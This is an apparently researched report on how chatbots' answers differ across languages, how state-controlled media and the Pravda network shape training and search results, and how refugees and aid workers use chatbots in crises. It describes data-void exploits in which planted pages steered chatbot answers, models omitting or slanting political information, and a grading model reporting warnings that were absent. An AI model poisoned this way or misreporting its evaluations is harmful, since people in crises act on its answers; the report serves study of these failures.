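A small gap may also mean that a model does poorly in every language. Gemma 3 1B lost less than a point because it could answer few of the questions in any language. To correct for this, Bajpai and colleagues compare how often a model answers each question correctly in the target languages and in the source language. They fit a straight line from zero through these pairs and call its slope the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score. A score of 100 means that the model does equally well in both. By this measure,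 Gemma 3 1B carries over only about half of its knowledge from the source language.

The transfer score has a different fault in that it counts chance errors as failures to carry facts between languages. Suppose a model answers each question correctly half the time in every language. Its transfer score is 50%, because half of the questions it gets right in the source language go wrong in the target language by chance. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, the transfer score rose from 66% to 78%, while the HAT score rose only from 81.7 to 84.6. Most of the apparent progress in carrying facts between languages was therefore better recall in general.

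Bajpai and colleagues conclude that progress on ECLeKTic has stalled, while newer models have nearly solved comparable tests of maths and reasoning. Their finding of a stall depends on how they group the models. The median HAT score was almost the same in both groups when an algorithm chose which newer models to group with the older ones. It was 65 for older models and 75 for newer ones when the researchers split them strictly at a knowledge cutoff of January 2025.

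Models transfer facts much better between languages that share a script. The average HAT score on ECLeKTic was 79.1 for these languages and 61.7 for languages with different scripts. On maths problems the two averages were almost identical, so the difficulty seems to lie in recalling facts rather than understanding questions. Direction also mattered in the earlier test of Gemini 2.0 Pro. The model carried over 79% of the facts it knew from Hindi sources to other languages, but only 60% of the facts it knew from sources in other languages to Hindi.

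Much of the accuracy that models lose on translated questions is due to names. When Piratla and colleagues put the names in translated ECLeKTic questions back into the source language, Gemini 2.0 models regained 60–70% of that accuracy. Amharic, Burmese and Pashto all use non-Latin scripts, so models probably have more difficulty using facts from English text to answer questions in these languages, though ECLeKTic doesn't cover any of the three.

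Goldman and colleagues also tested whether hints would help Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its overall success was 34.5% with the question alone, rose to 41.4% when the prompt named the source language, and reached 47.4% when the title of the Wikipedia article was added, so the model had stored some facts that it did not recall from the question alone. When given the relevant passage in the source language, it reached 94.3%. Reading a foreign-language passage was therefore much easier for the model than recalling the fact, although da Silva and Eicher found a reading gap as well.

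### Removing facts from Persian text

ECLeKTic relies on Wikipedia to infer which languages a model learned a fact in, because companies don't publish their training data. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead trained their own models and controlled what was in the training text.

1. They started with a model that had learned from English text and computer code, but no Persian.
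2. They compiled 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's death in Princeton. Of these, 386 concerned subjects known worldwide, and 114 concerned people and things from Iran or the wider Persian-speaking world.
3. They took a large collection of Persian web pages and removed every sentence that named the subject of any of these facts. This cut the collection by 8.5%.
4. They trained the English model further on the remaining Persian text, mixing in some English so that it would forget less of what it had learned.
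5. They tested the model in Persian by giving it each fact as a sentence with five possible endings and recording which ending it rated most probable.

The wrong endings were hard to rule out. If a question asked where an Iranian poet was born, for example, the alternatives were other large Iranian cities, so recognising the name as Persian was not enough to find the answer. Blind guessing would be right 20% of the time.

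The researchers trained other versions of the model for comparison.

| Persian training text | Right in Persian | Right in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 55.2% |
| Full collection | 46.6% | 52.6% |
| Without sentences naming both the subject and the answer | 40.0% | 52.8% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4% | 51.6% |
| Without random sentences unrelated to the facts | 47.2% | 54.2% |

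Training on the full Persian collection raised accuracy in Persian by 20.6 points. Removing the sentences about the subjects took away 14.2 of those points, or about two-thirds. The model could still answer most of the same questions in English, so it still had the facts, but its Persian answers had come mostly from Persian training text.

The last row of the table is a control. Deleting sentences about the subjects also leaves the model with less Persian to learn from, and that alone could lower its accuracy. Oji and colleagues therefore trained another model after deleting a similar amount of text at random, while keeping every sentence that named a subject or an answer. This model did as well as the one trained on the full collection, so the missing facts caused the drop, not the smaller amount of text.

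Deleting only the sentences that named both the subject and the answer had less effect. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model pieced some facts together from neighbouring sentences, which would let a model learn where someone died without reading a sentence that states it.

Some knowledge carried over from English to Persian. After the full removal, the model got 39.9% of facts right in Persian if it knew them in English, compared with 24.4% if it got them wrong in English. For the model with no Persian training, the two rates were almost the same.

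### How often the text mentions a subject

The facts that transferred from English to Persian were mostly about well-known subjects. When the model got a general fact right in English, it also got it right in Persian 41.5% of the time, compared with 25.0% for facts about Persian subjects. The two groups were about equally common in the Persian text before the removal, but in the English text the median general subject had 196,000 mentions and the median Persian subject had 284.

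The model got only 24 of the 114 facts about Iran right in English (21.1%), about what guessing would give. It got six of those 24 (25.0%) right in Persian too. Many of the 24 were probably lucky guesses, so the 25.0% is weak evidence that facts about Iran are harder to carry into Persian. The low English score does show that a few hundred mentions in English rarely taught this model a fact.

When the wrong endings were easier to rule out, the model appeared to do better on Persian subjects (55.2%) than on general ones (48.7%). A Persian name was often enough to identify the only plausible city. A chatbot could similarly give a believable answer about a local hospital by naming one in the right province.

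The effect of mentions is clearer when Oji and colleagues sort all the subjects by how often the English text mentions them. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions crossed over from English to Persian at close to the rate expected from a model with no Persian. For subjects with between 100,000 and 10 million mentions, 46–51% crossed over. But a model trained on the full Persian collection got 82% right for subjects with one to ten million English mentions, compared with 51% after the removal. So even a large amount of English text about a subject was a poor substitute for Persian text about it.

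A village or district hospital in the path of a flood presumably has closer to 284 mentions than 196,000. If there is little text about it in the local language either, a model may not know about it in any language. The Nigerian statistics test by Afolabi and colleagues fits this pattern, since the models knew few of the facts even in English.

The model in the Persian experiment had only 572 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot. Oji and colleagues cite Goldman and colleagues' finding that larger models recall more facts but do not carry over a much larger share of them. However, in that test of Qwen 2.5 models, the transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters before levelling off, so a model with more than 572 million would probably carry over more. The experiment also covers only Persian, whose script is entirely different from that of English.

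### Answers that scatter around the right one

Piratla and colleagues argue that large models can use most facts learned in one language when answering in another, but that their answers are less consistent. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation, began. In Hindi, the source language, the model confidently gave the right year, 1992. In other languages it gave a wider range of years, but their average was close to 1992. If the model could use the fact only in Hindi, its answers in other languages should have had no particular connection to that year.

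To describe this, they treat a model as giving a score to every possible answer and turning the scores into probabilities. Write the scores in the source language as *α*ₛ**z**. The vector **z** sets the relative scores of the answers, and the scale *α*ₛ determines how strongly the model favours the top one. In the target language there are two possibilities:

- For a share *π* of questions, the scores are *α*ₜ**z**, usually with a smaller scale. The same answer is still the most likely, but the others come up more often.
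- For the remaining 1 − *π*, the scores follow a different vector, and a different answer is the most likely.

Asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer corrects only one of the two kinds of error. It works when the answers scatter around the right one, but it makes the error more certain when the model favours a wrong answer.

Piratla and colleagues asked each question ten times in each language. As they combined more answers, the results in the source and target languages grew more alike. They measured how similar the combined answers were in meaning and estimated *π* at about 0.9 for ECLeKTic.

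The 90% estimate covers all questions, including those that the model gets right in every language, so it does not mean that 90% of the errors are scatter. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 59.9% of the questions correctly in the source language and 49.0% in the target languages, a gap of about 11 points. If the model could answer all of the other 10% of questions correctly in the source language, those questions could account for nearly the whole gap.

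The results for questions that ask for a year are stronger evidence, because software can mark those answers exactly. Combining up to ten answers raised accuracy in the target languages until the gap was no longer statistically significant for three of four models. But only about 18% of ECLeKTic questions, roughly 70, ask for a year, so a gap of several points could go undetected.

The largest improvement in the study came from adding translations of the question in five other languages to the prompt, not from majority voting. The translations raised DeepSeek-R1's overall success from 23.7% to 35.7%, and the other four models gained between 3.5 and 5.1 points. The translations came from the benchmark, where people had already checked them, so an ordinary user would not have them. They may also help by giving the model another spelling of a name it knows, in which case the improvement is not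 evidence of scatter.

### How a little doubt grows

If the scatter account is right, a model's confidence in the source language limits how unsure it can be in another. Let *p*ₛ be the probability that the model gives its most likely answer in the source language, and *p*ₜ the probability that it gives the same answer in the target language. With *m* possible answers and a relative scale *γ* = *α*ₜ/*α*ₛ between 0 and 1, Piratla and colleagues prove that

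*p*ₜ ≥ 1 / (1 + (*m* − 1)^(1−*γ*) × ((1 − *p*ₛ) / *p*ₛ)^*γ*)

Suppose there are ten possible answers, the relative scale is 0.5, and the model gives its top answer 90% of the time in the source language. In the worst case, the other nine answers share the remaining 10% equally, so each is 1/81 as likely as the top answer. Halving the scale takes the square root of that ratio, which makes each of them 1/9 as likely. Together, the nine are now as likely as the top answer, so

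*p*ₜ ≥ 1 / (1 + 9^0.5 × (0.1 / 0.9)^0.5) = 1 / (1 + 3 × 1/3) = 0.5

With a source confidence of 0.99, the same calculation gives 1 / (1 + 3 × 0.1005), or about 0.77. A model that is nearly certain in one language can therefore give a different answer almost a quarter of the time in another.

These are minimums. If a single rival answer had all of the remaining 10%, the top answer would keep a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

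The example also shows why voting can work. When the top answer has a probability of 0.5, each of the nine others has less than 0.06. A single reply would then be the top answer only half the time, but the most common of ten replies would be the top answer more than nine times in ten. The formula does not show whether that answer is true. A model that gives a wrong answer with high probability in the source language will tend to give the same wrong answer in other languages.

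### Do the two accounts conflict?

If a model never learned a fact about an obscure subject in the source language, it has no correct answer for its target-language answers to vary around. With five options and a source confidence of 0.2, the bound guarantees only 0.2 in the target language, which is the same as guessing. The small model was roughly at this level on Persian subjects.

The studies also seem to disagree about the effect of mentions, possibly because they counted different things. Piratla and colleagues counted the languages in which a name appears on the web, and found no clear relation between that number and the number of languages in which a model answers correctly. For example, Gemini knew in almost every language which part of the goddess's body fell at Pavagadh, though the name appears online only in Hindi, English and Korean. Oji and colleagues counted mentions in the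 language from which the model learned the fact, and a name that appears in only three languages can still be very common in one of them.

For well-known subjects, the scatter account conflicts with the results of Oji and colleagues, who always took the ending to which the model assigned the highest probability. Under that account, a smaller scale lowers the model's confidence but leaves the order of the answers unchanged. An ending that came first in English should therefore also have come first in Persian. For general facts this happened only 41.5% of the time, so scatter cannot explain most of that model's failures.

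The model's size may explain part of the disagreement, but the removal itself probably explains more, because it left the model with no examples of the subject's name in Persian spelling. ECLeKTic questions are less extreme, because a fact without a Wikipedia article in some language may still appear on other pages in that language. Piratla and colleagues say that their analysis may apply only to languages with enough training text, so it is a better guide to Hindi or Hebrew than to a language in which many local names hardly appear online. Settling the matter would require repeating the removal with a much larger model.

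*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that scatter is not the whole explanation. The test questions were about facts that Wikipedia covers in all 13 languages tested. Accuracy was 54.6% when the model was simply asked for an answer, and 62.1% when it first reasoned in the language of the question. Repeating this reasoning process 13 times and taking the majority answer gave 61.2%, whereas it should have improved accuracy if the remaining errors were mostly scatter.

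Letting the model choose another language to reason in worked better. A single answer scored 70.4%, and a majority vote of 13 answers scored 75.0%. Voting therefore helped only when the model could reason in other languages. On ECLeKTic, reasoning in English raised accuracy by 9 points over answering directly, while reasoning in a language the model chose after considering where the fact came from raised it by 15.

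Reasoning may already help newer chatbots use knowledge from one language in another. When Bajpai and colleagues cut Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning to a minimum, its gap on ECLeKTic grew from 8.0 to 13.4 points. When it reasoned normally about questions in the target languages, about 96% of its reasoning text was in English.

*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) tries to separate knowledge a model lacks from knowledge it has but fails to use. The study asked eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters to judge the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. Each model was scored on how often it rated a random true claim above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, the models scored 0.046 higher in English than in the other languages. The researchers then compared these judgements with what they could read from the models' internal activity. They attributed 0.026 of the difference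 to knowledge the models had encoded less well outside English, and 0.021 to knowledge the models had encoded but used less well. Both problems therefore seem to contribute, at least when models of this size judge claims.

### Events after training

Neither account explains errors about a flood that began after the model's training ended. For news of such a flood, the chatbot relies on search, and it has fewer pages to find in a language with few news sites. Pages in a language with more text online may also rank above them, as English pages did in the Hindi news test.

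The chatbot must then choose between the pages it finds. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where's Waldo?* with facts that dated from after each model's knowledge cutoff and appeared in a French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia article but not in the English one. They gave eight models both articles and asked the same question in English and in the other language. The five larger models did about equally well in both languages. The three small open-weight models did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English.

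But when the researchers altered the English article to contradict the other one, for example by giving a different date or number, all eight models tended to follow the article in the language of the question. On average, they gave the non-English article's answer 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in that language than when it was in English. The preference remained when the researchers reversed the roles of the two articles. GPT-5.5 then gave the English article's answer to 76.5% of the questions in English and to 20.4% of the same questions in the other language.

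These contradictions were artificial, and the models had little information for judging which article was right. Real pages have dates and publishers that might help a chatbot choose between them, or at least tell the user that they conflict. If the chatbot ignores the dates and publishers, someone who asks in Bengali about a flood could get yesterday's death toll from the only Bengali page in the results, even if an English page there has today's.

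## How does control over the text in a language shape the answers?

Even when a language has plenty of text online, a model can learn a one-sided account from it if a government decides much of what people publish. Chinese is among the languages with the most text, but the Chinese state scripts some of its news and restricts the rest. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such control affects chatbots' answers. Their six studies trace state text from web pages to training data to answers, but experiments support only some of these links.

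| Step | Models or data | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for state text in an open training set | CulturaX | 1.64% of Chinese documents match | Direct count |
| Check whether commercial models have memorised it | GPT and Claude models | Models complete 3–10% of typical phrases | Indirect sign |
| Train a model on more of it | Llama 2 13B | More pro-government than the original model in nearly 80% of comparisons | Experiment on training text |
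| Ask the same questions in Chinese and English | GPT-3.5, with human raters | Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons | Experiment on prompt language |
| Repeat with real users' questions | GPT and Claude models | Same direction | Experiment on prompt language |
| Compare 37 countries | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet | National-language answers favour the government more where the press is less free | Correlation |

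### State text in training data

Waight and colleagues collected two sets of what they call state-coordinated media: about 530,000 newspaper articles based on central government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for the same wording in CulturaX, a public training set derived from Common Crawl, and counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Two research assistants checked a sample of the weaker matches, and one saw copying in 86% of them and the other in 95%.

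The share was close to that average for pages about football or the weather, but ranged from 3% to 24% for pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

Documents matching state-coordinated text outnumber documents from the Chinese Wikipedia website by about 41 to 1. That ratio overstates the difference because it includes copies of state text on any site, but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When Waight and colleagues searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, state-coordinated text was still 12 times as common.

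Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The rest were presumably reposts and other pages that reused official wording, so a developer could not remove most of this text by blocking state websites. Independent outlets can also pass on state media's material. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference* (Schlessinger et al., 2025) estimates that when the independent Russian station Radio Echo Moscow used a quotation after state media had, state media's use was the cause about a quarter of the time.

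Waight and colleagues also looked for traces of state text in commercial models. They took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media and gave each model the first ten words of each phrase. The models completed 3% to nearly 10% of the phrases almost word for word, at least as often as they did for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. The models had therefore probably learned from the state text, though this doesn't show that it affected their answers.

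### Training a model on more state text

Only one of the six studies changed a model's training text and measured the effect. Waight and colleagues used Llama 2, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese text. They further trained copies on scripted news, on other articles from state-controlled newspapers, or on general Chinese web pages. They then taught every copy to answer questions, using the same English examples, and had GPT-4o compare each copy's answers about China with the original model's. A copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of the comparisons in Chinese, where 50% would mean no difference.

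All three kinds of text moved the answers in the government's favour, so part of the change came from training on more Chinese of any kind. But scripted news had the largest effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 general web pages both answered yes. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

The 80% is a result for Llama 2, not an estimate of the effect on ChatGPT. A reviewer for *Nature*, which published the paper, objected that commercial models learn from state text mixed with neutral and critical text, whereas Llama 2 was given state text in concentrated form. Waight and colleagues agree that they can't reproduce commercial training. They add that text tends to influence a model more when it comes late in training, as the state articles did here.

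### The same question in two languages

The next study put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English. The researchers translated each pair of answers into one language so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each was first written in. The assistants picked the Chinese answer as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

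Language models used as judges rated the Chinese answer more favourable 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions that real users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These experiments vary the prompt language but not the training text. They show that asking in Chinese changes the answer, but not why. They also don't show which answer is more accurate, since the English one could be too harsh.

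To see whether the pattern held beyond China, the researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Four models answered about 134 questions on each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in English and in the national language. The answers in the national language more often favoured the government where the press was less free. Where the press was freest, they were about as favourable as the English answers, or slightly less so.

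That result is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press may also differ in how much text they have online or how people there write about politics. The trend did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China instead, which rules out the explanation that some languages just produce more positive answers. The 37 countries include Ukraine, Haiti and Nepal, but not Ethiopia, Myanmar or Afghanistan.

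### Newer models

Waight and colleagues have since repeated the 37-country comparison on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Messing, a co-author, reports that answers in a country's national language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. They also completed phrases from state media far more often than the older models did.

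The two rounds are not exactly comparable. The original study judged refusals like any other answer, while *Cross-National Audit*, the page that presents the new results, leaves out every question that a model refused in either language. This exclusion makes little difference for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so its score covers only the rest.

A model whose answers differ little between two languages can still favour one side in both. *Cross-Model Audit* compares the newer models with one another in the same language, and by that measure DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

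### From a favourable tone to a false fact

None of these comparisons shows that a chatbot gives false facts about a crisis, because the raters judged which answer was more favourable. A chatbot can praise a government's response to a flood and still report the right number of deaths.

Control over text could still lead chatbots to give false answers, especially if it keeps true information from being published. According to *DeepSeek for healthcare*, Chinese authorities reported in early 2020 that there was no clear evidence that COVID-19 spread from person to person, and restricted health workers from sharing evidence that it did. A model trained only on Chinese news from those weeks would have learned the official claim and little to contradict it. Later reports corrected the claim, but they would not have helped anyone who asked at the start.

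More often, control over the text may lead chatbots to omit information. When asked about the Chinese government's past failures in public health, DeepSeek's model recommended focusing on the government's achievements.

In a small factual test in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus at what age children should receive particular vaccine doses. They asked in the main languages of 59 countries and compared the answers with official schedules. Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, the models gave the American age 51–69% of the time. GPT-4o gave the national age in an estimated 8% of cases when 60% of the language's speakers lived in the country, and in 17% when 98% did.

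A country's own institutions seem to influence factual answers, especially when few people elsewhere use the language. For vaccines, that influence would be welcome because parents need the national schedule. But the American schedule influenced the answers far more than national ones did. The questions didn't name a country, so some of the errors might disappear if parents mentioned where they lived.

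When a chatbot answers a question about a new crisis, its training text mainly affects the background and framing, because the latest facts come from search. NewsGuard's audit found more false claims in Mandarin than in English, but it couldn't separate the effect of training text from that of search results.

### Other reasons for a favourable answer

Safety training mostly in English could produce some of the same differences by making a model's English answers more critical of authoritarian governments while its Chinese answers stay closer to the original text. Waight and colleagues replied to a reviewer that such training often carries over between languages, which should narrow the gap. Without access to the companies' models at each stage of training, outsiders can't measure how much each cause contributes.

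A model may also avoid criticising some governments, whatever language it is answering in. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions. The Board asked ten commercial models to write political criticism of leaders in ten countries. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the five countries that restrict political speech and 14% of requests about the five freer countries.

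The Board sent its requests from Australia, where Thai and Cambodian laws don't apply. Yet Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning cited those countries' criminal laws or bans on insulting the monarchy in nearly all of its refusals about them. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so developers can avoid the problem. However, the test concerned writing protest material, and a model that refuses to write a flyer may still answer a question about a government's mistakes.

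For Chinese models, the law is another cause. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) notes that Chinese rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Buyl and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, add that the causes are hard to separate because a developer's home region affects its training data, supported languages and moderation rules together.

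Waight and colleagues believe that state media's influence on models has so far been indirect and unintentional. Researchers disagree about whether a Russian network is now trying to influence chatbots, and whether it is succeeding.

### Data voids and the Pravda network

Propaganda is most likely to reach a chatbot's answer in a data void, where few credible pages compete with it. Search users can see that the results are few and odd, but a chatbot may turn those results into a fluent paragraph that hides these signs.

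In January 2025, Russian state media invented a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen and reported that he had died in a missile strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. No reliable outlet had written about him. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that several chatbots repeated the story as fact. Breaking news can open a similar gap in reliable coverage for a few hours, when many people are searching and few credible reports exist.

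Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, argues that the Pravda network deliberately exploits such gaps. Its roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites a count of over 3.6 million articles that the network published in 2024. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on false claims that the network had spread, and reported that they repeated the claims about a third of the time. Some researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for the tactic of flooding the web with text in the hope that language models will learn from it or find it in a search.

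There is some evidence that pro-Kremlin propagandists intend to influence AI. One of them, John Mark Dougan, told a meeting in Moscow that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

In April 2025, researchers in Manchester and Bern gave four chatbots 13 English prompts about claims from the Pravda network. Only 21 of 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot. Only four of those 34 used the links to support a false claim, but about a third of the other 30 presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

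All 34 answers with links came from narrow prompts about details that few other outlets had covered, and none came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful flooding should have produced links for both kinds of prompt, so they attribute the links to data voids. This evidence is suggestive at best, because only three prompts asked about widely debunked claims.

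The choice of questions probably explains some of the difference between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues also say that NewsGuard counted some answers as repeating a claim even though they had flagged it as disinformation, while Sadeghi says that the chatbots repeated the claims as fact. Nobody outside NewsGuard can check this, because it has not published its full set of prompts.

The two explanations are compatible, since someone can fill a data void on purpose. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) did so in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, an experiment with ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. They published a single page on each of 56 thinly covered topics, and 31% of the answers included the page's content or a link to it. The chatbots attached a warning to only about a quarter of the material they cited or used. A propagandist may therefore not need millions of articles,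 at least for a topic that nobody else has covered.

It is less clear whether the Pravda network has changed what models learn in training. A link in an answer shows that a chatbot found a page by searching, but not what the model learned in training. Testing models on phrases typical of the network, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media, would help answer this. The network's material could also reach models through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on Wikipedia pages in 44 languages.

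The results in English may not hold elsewhere, because English has the most credible coverage to compete with propaganda. Sadeghi cites tests by the *Times* of London and a Nordic research centre that found chatbots especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. The Nordic countries have some of the freest media in the world, so a free press at home doesn't prevent chatbots from citing a foreign government's text in the local language.

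About 40 of the network's sites are in Russian and have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In English, chatbots cited the network most often when answering narrow, local questions. A Russian speaker near the front who asks about shelling in one of those regions is asking the same kind of question.

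## What do these gaps mean for people in a crisis?

A worse answer harms someone only if that person, or someone helping them, asks a chatbot and acts on the reply. No one seems to have published how many people in wars, disasters or refugee camps ask chatbots for crisis information, or which languages they use. The best available evidence comes from news surveys, donated chat histories and a study of volunteers in Sudan.

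### Who asks chatbots

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its 2026 report on news habits. The share who use a chatbot for news every week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the University of Oxford. Press Gazette reports no rise in the United Kingdom or the United States, so the growth came from other countries. The Decoder describes a chart from the same report in which Nigeria, Kenya, India and South Africa rank comparatively high for both using chatbots for news and trusting them.

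The survey covers news in general, and only people with internet access could answer it. The *World Disasters Report 2026*, from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), cites an estimate that 2.6 billion people remain offline. They can get a chatbot's answer only through someone else, and women, older adults and people in the least developed countries are overrepresented among them.

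*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) is based on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, about 202,590 conversations in total. Health was the most common topic in India and Brazil, at 8–9% of conversations. Translation between Urdu and English was the most common topic in Pakistan, and current affairs was the second most common in Nigeria, both at about 7%. Nearly a third of the health conversations in India were not in English.

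All the participants did paid online tasks through a crowdsourcing site, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most people in their countries. The researchers did not check whether ChatGPT's answers were right and had no separate category for crises.

*Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (Ali, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the closest look at chatbot use inside a war. It covers Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, a network of more than 26,000 volunteers who run community kitchens, support hospitals and distribute aid. The researchers interviewed 15 volunteers and surveyed 89, of whom 49 (55%) used generative AI in this work, mostly ChatGPT and Gemini on their own phones.

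Of the 49 respondents, 26 worked mainly in Arabic, 21 used both Arabic and English, and only one worked mainly in English. About half of all respondents agreed that the tools did worse in Arabic or local dialects than in English, while 36% disagreed. These figures reflect respondents' impressions rather than measured performance. Arabic is also not enough for everyone the volunteers help. One volunteer told the researchers that many people near the border with Chad do not understand it, so somebody has to explain things in the local language.

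Volunteers most often used AI for translation, data analysis and writing social media posts, but some described uses closer to an emergency. One imagined a girl having a seizure in a shelter when travelling to a doctor would put her life at risk, and said that asking AI would be quickest. Another had used Gemini to judge from photographs whether shadows would fall on the solar panels of a dialysis centre. He had no measuring tape and did not expect to be able to return. He later discussed the answer with the engineer, who had already allowed for the problem.

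The 55% figure does not apply to the whole network, because the researchers recruited through existing contacts and mostly reached people with a connection. It also describes volunteers, not the displaced people they serve. The number of displaced people who ask a chatbot themselves is unknown.

### What aid organisations have deployed

The International Rescue Committee (IRC) runs an information service, Signpost, in nearly 30 countries and 25 languages. In 2024 it began testing chatbots built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in El Salvador, Kenya, Greece and Italy, in 11 languages, according to The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024). The IRC has now piloted the system in eight countries, mostly to support staff, though in some places the public uses it directly.

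The IRC reports that its early pilots met its quality standards about 75% of the time and that staff had to review the answers before sending them. It has not broken down the 75% figure by language, so quality could be similar in every language or could be, for example, 90% in Spanish and 50% in a language with little text online.

Other organisations use AI for narrower tasks. UNHCR's *CareLine* (2026) describes the UN refugee agency's tool for Asia and the Pacific, which detects duplicate emails from refugees, sorts messages by subject and helps staff decide which to handle first. Staff make all decisions about individuals. Alternatives Humanitaires notes that the American Red Cross's chatbot, Clara, runs on decision trees. A decision tree leads the user through prepared options, so it is unlikely to invent a shelter, but somebody has to prepare those options in each language.

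Much of the use is less formal. In a January 2026 survey by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy (2026), aid workers listed translation and multilingual communication among their main uses of AI. They usually used commercial tools such as ChatGPT, and about a quarter said that no staff in their organisation had received training. An aid worker may therefore paste a chatbot's wording into a message, and a refugee who has never used a chatbot may act on it.

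### Refugees' questions in four languages

Few tests have used the questions that displaced people ask. One such test came from Taraaz, a non-profit that studies technology and human rights, and Respond Crisis Translation, a group that translates for refugees and asylum seekers. Experts wrote 120 prompts on subjects such as healthcare, asylum procedures, enrolling a child in school and digital surveillance. The two groups collected answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small.

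Eight linguists compared English answers with answers in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto or Sorani Kurdish, which is spoken mainly in Iraq and Iran. The published dataset, Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025), contains 655 evaluations on six criteria:

- whether the person could act on the advice
- factual accuracy
- tone and empathy
- non-discrimination
- safety and privacy
- refusals and access to information

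Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* reports that all three models did worse in other languages than in English. Their answers contained more language errors, suited the person's situation less well, and were less empathetic and harder to act on. The gaps were largest in Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. A Kurdish linguist said some of the output was complete nonsense.

The linguists made 655 evaluations, but covering every prompt for every model in every language would have taken 1,440. Each evaluation compares one of the four languages with English, so the gap with English is reasonably reliable. The ranking of the four languages is less reliable, because the linguists may have seen different prompts in each language and some may have marked more harshly than others.

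One prompt came from a person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss who could not see a doctor because they were undocumented. These symptoms can be signs of tuberculosis. In every evaluation outside English, the model gave a list of herbal remedies. In English, Gemini sometimes refused to give the list, said the symptoms were serious and advised professional care, but it never did so in Pashto, Arabic or Kurdish.

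English speakers got the warning only some of the time, so they could not count on it, and speakers of the other languages never got it.

In another case, a chatbot answering in Farsi about a political refugee advised contacting the Iranian embassy. For somebody who has fled the Iranian government, doing so could reveal where they are and put relatives at home in danger. Respond Crisis Translation does not report the advice in the English answer, so this case shows a dangerous error in Farsi but not necessarily a gap between languages.

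The linguists saw other answers that also assumed public institutions are safe for whoever is asking. One model's answer advised the family of an undocumented child to contact the local authorities about school, which could lead to detention. The answer did not account for the fact that some people have reason to fear officials, and better Farsi or Arabic would not fix that.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the answers, including its own. The linguists flagged differences in tone and empathy in 241 of the 655 cases (37%), while Gemini flagged them in 159 (24%). Tone is partly a matter of opinion, so the lower count does not prove that Gemini was wrong. It made clearer mistakes elsewhere, sometimes reporting a safety warning that was not in the answer. It also never chose "unsure", an option the linguists often used when judging fairness.

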